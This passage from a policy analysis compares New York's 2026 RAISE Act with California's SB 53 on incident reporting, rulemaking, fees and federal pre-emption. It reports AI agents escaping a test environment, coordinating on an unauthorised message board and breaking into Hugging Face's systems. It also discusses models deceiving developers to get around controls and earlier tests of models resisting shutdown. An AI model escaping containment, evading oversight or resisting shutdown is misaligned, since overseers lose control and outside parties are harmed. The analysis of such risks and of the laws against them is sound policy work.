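- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

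Only the deception item can apply before anyone is hurt. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, so the test in which a model raised its own computing limit and then lied about it would probably not qualify. The June text had no such exception, so a developer that saw a model act on its own in a test would have had to report it if the result was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

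The new list also leaves out some large financial losses. If a model, acting without instructions, carried out a cyberattack that cost its victims $400 million but injured nobody, the June text would almost certainly have required a report. Under the 2026 text, the developer could argue that the damage was below $1 billion and that no catastrophic risk had materialized. The office might answer that the attack was the same danger on a smaller scale, but the wording better supports the developer's reading.

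The part of SB 53 that protects employees uses a slightly broader definition, which also covers the theft of weights if it causes property damage. New York copied only the narrower definition. Gounardes has said Hochul's office insisted on California's approach to incident reporting, but neither the findings nor the published passages of her memorandum give a reason.

New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The difference is smaller in emergencies, because both laws require companies to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's shorter deadline matters most when the immediate danger has passed, or when a model has deceived its developer and nobody has yet been hurt.

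The ninth finding, on prompt reporting, supports a short deadline in general. But California's legislators made almost the same finding and chose 15 days. New York's legislators also deleted the words about assessing and responding to a threat, which would have been the best argument for earlier reporting.

The 2026 text adds a way for the public to report incidents, as SB 53 does and as the California report recommended. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

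Under the June text, the attorney general would have received every incident report directly. Now the reports go to the office, which must consider forwarding them to the attorney general but can decide not to. The attorney general, who can seek fines, may therefore depend on the office to learn of a violation. New York's office can share reports with other government bodies more freely than California's agencies can. California officials must "strongly consider" risks such as the loss of trade secrets before sharing a report, while New York officials may choose whether to consider them.

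### Rules, fees and owners

The office's power to make rules is New York's largest addition to SB 53. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can make rules only to designate federal standards that companies may follow in place of the state's reporting rules. Another department recommends changes to the law's main definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

New York's office has the equivalent power over federal standards, on the added condition that companies send it copies of their federal reports. It can also adopt any rules needed to carry out the Act, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. Legislators gave three examples: reporting what happened after an incident, sharing safety plans, and sending frameworks to the office.

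The office could use this power to fill some of the gaps in the text, for example by requiring large developers to hand over unredacted frameworks or to report the theft of model weights when nobody has been injured. A company could object that the legislature defined "critical safety incident" and that the office may not expand the definition. The office would have a good reply if it created a separate report for the theft instead of calling it a critical safety incident.

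It almost certainly could not restore the deployment ban, because a ban is not a reporting or publication requirement. It also could not easily change the revenue threshold, which is part of the statute. Both changes would have to come from a later legislature.

The findings don't mention the rulemaking power. Hochul's complaint about vague duties would have been a sensible reason for it, since an agency can write detailed instructions and revise them faster than a legislature can. But the power makes the law less like California's, and each new rule would widen the difference.

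Large developers must pay for the office. The Department of Financial Services divides the office's costs among them in "pro rata shares", a term the Act does not define. If the office cost a hypothetical $5 million a year and ten companies paid equal shares, each would owe $500,000, half the maximum fine for a first violation.

Each large developer must also file a statement naming three contact people and the company's owners. A privately held company must list everyone who has owned 5% or more at any time in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and many public companies have no such owner.

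A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed its ownership statement and paid its share of the fees. No other rule in the 2026 text forbids a company to operate a model. The office can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information, and it can collect unpaid fees. Neither the fees nor the ownership statement comes from SB 53, and the findings include no reason for either.

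Copying from SB 53 left at least one error in the RAISE Act. SB 53 puts the duty to submit summaries of internal risk in its transparency section. New York's legislators moved that duty to the reporting section, but the clause exempting the summaries from public-records requests still refers to the transparency section. Someone requesting the summaries could argue that they are not exempt. A court would probably treat the reference as a mistake, since the Act elsewhere requires the office to protect the same summaries from unauthorised access.

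Similarly, the penalty clause in the section on ownership statements applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. Legislators almost certainly meant a frontier model operated by a large frontier developer.

### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law.

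Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the reporting employee monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with their directors and officers every quarter. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway.

New York copied none of SB 53's whistleblower rules and also omitted California's finding on whistleblowers. Bores said that New York's general labor law already covers most or all of the same conduct. California also had a general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly leaves in force, but its legislators still thought separate rules were worthwhile. New York's general law may protect an engineer from being fired for reporting a danger, but the RAISE Act does not require any company to provide an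 anonymous way to report one.

California's whistleblower protection is narrower than the one in Bores's March 2025 text, which was not limited to employees. New York ended up with neither, and Hochul's wish for the same rules as California can't explain that, because copying SB 53 in full would have included California's protection.

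## The state office, the first rules and the incidents of 2026

Hochul signed the 2026 text on 27 March, nine months before it was due to take effect, and the state used the time to set up the office that will carry it out. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. By September Hochul was considering stricter rules than the ones she had negotiated, while members of Congress were drafting federal laws that would override New York's.

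### The office and its first appointment

The state office is named Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Its mission is wider than the RAISE Act. A July release from the governor, EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, describes DIGIT as a central body for online safety and technology that will start with the large AI developers.

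On 21 September Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the Act. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that he is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham's law school and used to run compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company. This background prepares him well to check whether companies have filed the required documents, but judging whether they have tested their models properly takes technical skill, so much depends on the office's next hires. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Department of Financial Services staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act, and that more full-time employees would join in the following weeks and months.

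The state budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff but had not said how large the office would be, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. Large developers must fund the office. If the $10.4 million were one year's cost and ten developers split it equally, each would pay $1.04 million, slightly more than the maximum fine for a first violation.

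Two other bodies will share the work. On 10 November Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will test AI systems independently. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the center has $55 million in donations and capital and will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. A week after the launch, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit.

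The center partly replaces the outside audit that the sponsors dropped in June 2025, but it has no right to inspect a company. It can study only what companies disclose, and it has no access to models they haven't released, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out. This limit matters because a company's most capable model is often one it is still testing.

### Registration and filing

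DIGIT opened its registration portal in November. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, describes what the department had told companies by the end of that month.

| Filing | Who files | When |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and ownership statement | Large developers | By 1 January 2027, then every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information changes materially |
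| Report of a critical safety incident | All covered developers | Within 72 hours; the developer can amend the report later |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, unless the office agrees to another schedule |

The department issued the quarterly deadline as guidance. The deadline fills in a detail of the statute and doesn't use the office's broader power to create new reporting duties. If the first quarter of 2027 is covered, the first summaries will be due on 30 April.

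An incident report must state whether the company was using the model internally, in addition to the date, the reasons and the short description that the 2025 texts required, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Because companies can amend their reports, they can more easily meet the 72-hour deadline by reporting what they know and correcting the account as they investigate.

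The office must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The list will be the first official record of which companies the law covers, and a missing name will be easy to notice.

The consequences for a company that refuses to register are less clear. A state spokesperson told reporters that New York could take action but gave no details. The Act's daily penalty of $1,000 comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to owe it. The ban on operating a frontier model in New York without a filed statement is a much stronger threat, if the state is willing to enforce it.

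### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models escaped the restricted test environment and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own models had probably been responsible.

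METR investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

No New York law required a report, because the legislature had repealed the June 2025 text and its replacement had not yet taken effect. The event is still a useful test of both definitions. The analysis below is an interpretation of their wording, since no New York court or agency has applied either one to the case.

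OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident under the June 2025 text. The models acted in a way no user had requested and OpenAI's controls failed, both of which are reportable kinds of incident under that text. The event also seems to be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, because the models broke into a company's computers without meaningful human intervention, which would be a serious crime if a person did it. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) makes the same comparison, referring to "white-collar felonies if it were human".

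The June text required only that the event show an increased risk, which would have weakened any argument from OpenAI that the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. OpenAI could have argued more strongly that it had asked the models to hack, but the request was for a test and did not extend to a real company. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, the 72 hours would have ended on 23 July.

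The June text's ban on dangerous releases would probably not have applied, because its definition of deployment excluded evaluation.

Under the 2026 text, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the incident. The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and only one comes close to covering it.

| Kind of incident | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of, alteration of or unauthorised access to model weights, causing death or injury | No, since there was no known injury |
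| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | No, since it requires more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No, although OpenAI did lose control of the agents |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last item excludes a test designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just went unnoticed. Using an unauthorised message board gets around a control, but the Act also requires deception. If the agents had disguised their messages or given false accounts of their work, the case for a report would be much stronger.

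OpenAI might also have disputed whether New York had jurisdiction, since both texts require some connection to the state. If the agents ran on an unreleased model on computers outside the state, the company could argue that New York's law did not apply to them.

The 2026 text might still have produced some information, but slowly. A quarterly summary covering July would have been due on 30 October, more than three months after OpenAI identified its agents, and would have summarised the company's risk assessments, which need not describe a particular incident. The attorney general could have sought a fine if OpenAI had broken its own published framework.

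California's SB 53, which has the same list of incidents, was already in force in July, so OpenAI faced the same question there, with a longer deadline. If California's officials or courts settle what counts as deception, New York's office will probably take notice, because New York's definition came from California's.

A legal duty to report would not have made this incident public much sooner, since OpenAI's role came out in the same week that it identified its agents. The duty matters more when the victim doesn't notice or the developer would rather keep quiet. The 2026 text mostly drops the June text's coverage of serious escapes that hurt nobody, though that is when a warning is most useful.

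### Hochul's reasons in September

When Hochul introduced Gilman at a news conference on 21 September, she said the state could also consider requiring a "kill switch", the shutdown mechanism that Bores had left out of the RAISE Act. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called this a "significant about-face" for a governor who had weakened the bill a year earlier. Hochul had not proposed any wording, and it was unclear whether the company or the government would control the switch.

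Hochul blamed Washington for failing to act in both December 2025 and September 2026, but in September she put danger first. In December she also wanted clearer duties and one benchmark shared with California, and her press release, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* (EIN Presswire), barely mentioned danger. It also repeated, without a source, Gounardes's claim that AI was evolving faster than any technology in history. In September she said the law was necessary so that progress "does not come at our own peril" and that the technology was changing "at warp speed".

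Her main evidence was that the people building the most powerful systems were "sounding the alarm". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An Anthropic researcher had also resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

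The executives' warnings are evidence of opinion, like the survey and open letter that Bores cited in March 2025. They are somewhat stronger evidence than the letter because the executives' companies would lose money by slowing down. President Trump drew the opposite conclusion, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". An established company might welcome rules that hold back its competitors, but that motive doesn't explain a call to slow its own work.

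The break-ins, which Spangler describes as the background to Hochul's announcement, were better evidence for her argument than the 2025 tests in which models resisted shutdown. Those tests took place in artificial settings with no real victim, while at Hugging Face the models got into a real company's systems.

But a kill switch would not have stopped that attack, because OpenAI didn't find out that its agents were responsible until a week after it had ended. Monitoring the test environment would have helped sooner. A switch would be more useful against a model that people can see misbehaving, provided the model can't interfere with the switch. It would do little about copies of an open model, as opponents of SB 1047 had argued. Newsom, who vetoed that bill, had recently proposed a kill switch himself, so Hochul was again following California on this point.

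She was also running for re-election. In *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (Willard, 2026), the reporter Jon Campbell describes her moving from champion of AI to sceptic as public opinion turned against it. In May she said she was not considering a full moratorium on new data centers, but in July she ordered one of up to a year and then promoted it in her campaign. The timing suggests that politics played some part in her change of mind, though the July incident and the executives' warnings also gave her reasons.

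Hochul has been more willing to sign rules on present-day harm to children. On 28 October she signed a law, sponsored by Kristen Gonzalez and Bores, that prohibits chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves. The law is much closer to what the parents who wrote to her in December 2025 thought the RAISE Act would do. In November she signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots, after vetoing another AI bill.

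### The sponsors' second bill

Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright have introduced a follow-up bill, S10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* and PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describe its main provisions:

- annual outside audits, with safety examiners licensed by the state;
- risk assessments every 90 days;
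- quarterly reports on computing resources and on how much AI research a company has automated;
- notice within 72 hours of a significant increase in risk or in automated research;
- certification of filings by a senior officer;
- power for regulators to restrict some computing when serious risks arise.

Several of these would restore provisions the sponsors lost in 2025. Audits would return, and a state licence for auditors would partly answer the old complaint that no competent auditors existed. The 72-hour notice of increased risk resembles the June 2025 rule on incidents, which Gounardes had said he would try to bring back. The notice requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

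The bill would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. A company with little revenue that had spent $2 billion in that time is exempt from most of the 2026 text but would have to follow the bill. A company that had spent $150 million would remain outside the bill unless its revenue passed $500 million.

Fines would be up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. After ten days they could reach the June 2025 maximums of $10 million and $30 million. A first violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under the 2026 text. Daily fines put pressure on a company to fix a continuing problem, such as a missing framework, but matter less for a single late report.

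The power to restrict computing is the biggest change. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) lists it alongside the audits as a way to give regulators more authority over how companies develop models. The June 2025 ban applied only to releasing or using a model, while this power could interrupt a model's development. The industry would probably object to it even more strongly than to the ban. As with the ban, supporters would need better evidence of danger than a disclosure law requires.

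On 2 November the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee. The legislature's two-year term ends with 2026, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in January.

### The argument over the incidents

Bores and Gounardes joined Hochul at the September news conference, but members of Congress referred to the break-ins most directly. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the one at Hugging Face when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency develop ways to track and control AI agents. When George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to monitor AI that helps build other AI, he said that AI systems had broken out of their test environments, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. Participation in the bill's testing would remain voluntary.

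Opponents of state regulation mostly did not dispute what had happened. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". This argument is about who should regulate and does not depend on whether any agent had escaped. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that legislation couldn't be rushed.

The incident supports rules on testing and containment more than it supports the whole case for the RAISE Act. It shows that models could act together, without instructions, against a real target, and that their developer could take a week to connect them to the attack. It doesn't show that they could cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's report that it had blocked people trying to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons is more relevant to the other danger the Act covers.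 But blocked attempts are also weak evidence of what those people could have achieved.

### Federal bills that would copy the Act and override it

In 2025 Congress considered blocking state AI laws without replacing them. In 2026 several federal proposals borrowed the states' rules but would override the state laws. On 2 June OpenAI published a plan to write SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and pre-empt the states' own laws. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism" (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

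Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would put binding duties on frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as New York's. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft would displace, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models. States would keep their authority over activities at or after a model's deployment, so parts of the RAISE Act, such as the reports due with each release, might have survived.

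In July the same two representatives introduced the Frontier Act, a more direct threat to New York's law because it would displace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsor's summary lists the RAISE Act among the laws the bill would override, according to *Congress moves at tech pace the Frontier Act*, an online analysis. Since the RAISE Act consists mostly of transparency and incident reporting rules, little would remain besides registration and fees. The Frontier Act would also displace the audit requirements in the RAISE Act 2.0, though perhaps not its computing restrictions.

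New Yorkers would not necessarily be less safe under the Frontier Act. It would license independent organisations to assess companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That is stronger than anything in the 2026 text and closer to the ban that both New York houses passed in June 2025. However, the online analysis warns that a court might strike down the federal rules, which could leave New York with neither those rules nor its own law.

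Other federal bills would add to the RAISE Act's rules. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Bills from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks.

The November midterms gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that overriding a veto of a strong AI bill would be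 hard, but sees signs that incident reporting, whistleblower protections and kill switches might attract enough support.

A federal law that only blocked state AI rules now looks unlikely to pass, since Democrats will control both houses from January. A law that replaced the RAISE Act with similar or stronger federal duties is more plausible, but Trump could veto it. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that an executive order rules out mandatory licensing of models before release. The RAISE Act requires no such licence, so the order does not conflict with it. The more immediate federal threat is a lawsuit, because the Justice Department task force that Trump created in December 2025 can challenge a state law without waiting for Congress.

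State requirements are also diverging. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires the independent audits that New York dropped. The largest developers will then face different reporting deadlines in California and New York, and an audit in Illinois. This weakens Hochul's 2025 claim of a unified benchmark and gives companies a stronger reason to want a federal law. Still, all three states require companies to publish their safety plans, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on that requirement in the United States and abroad.
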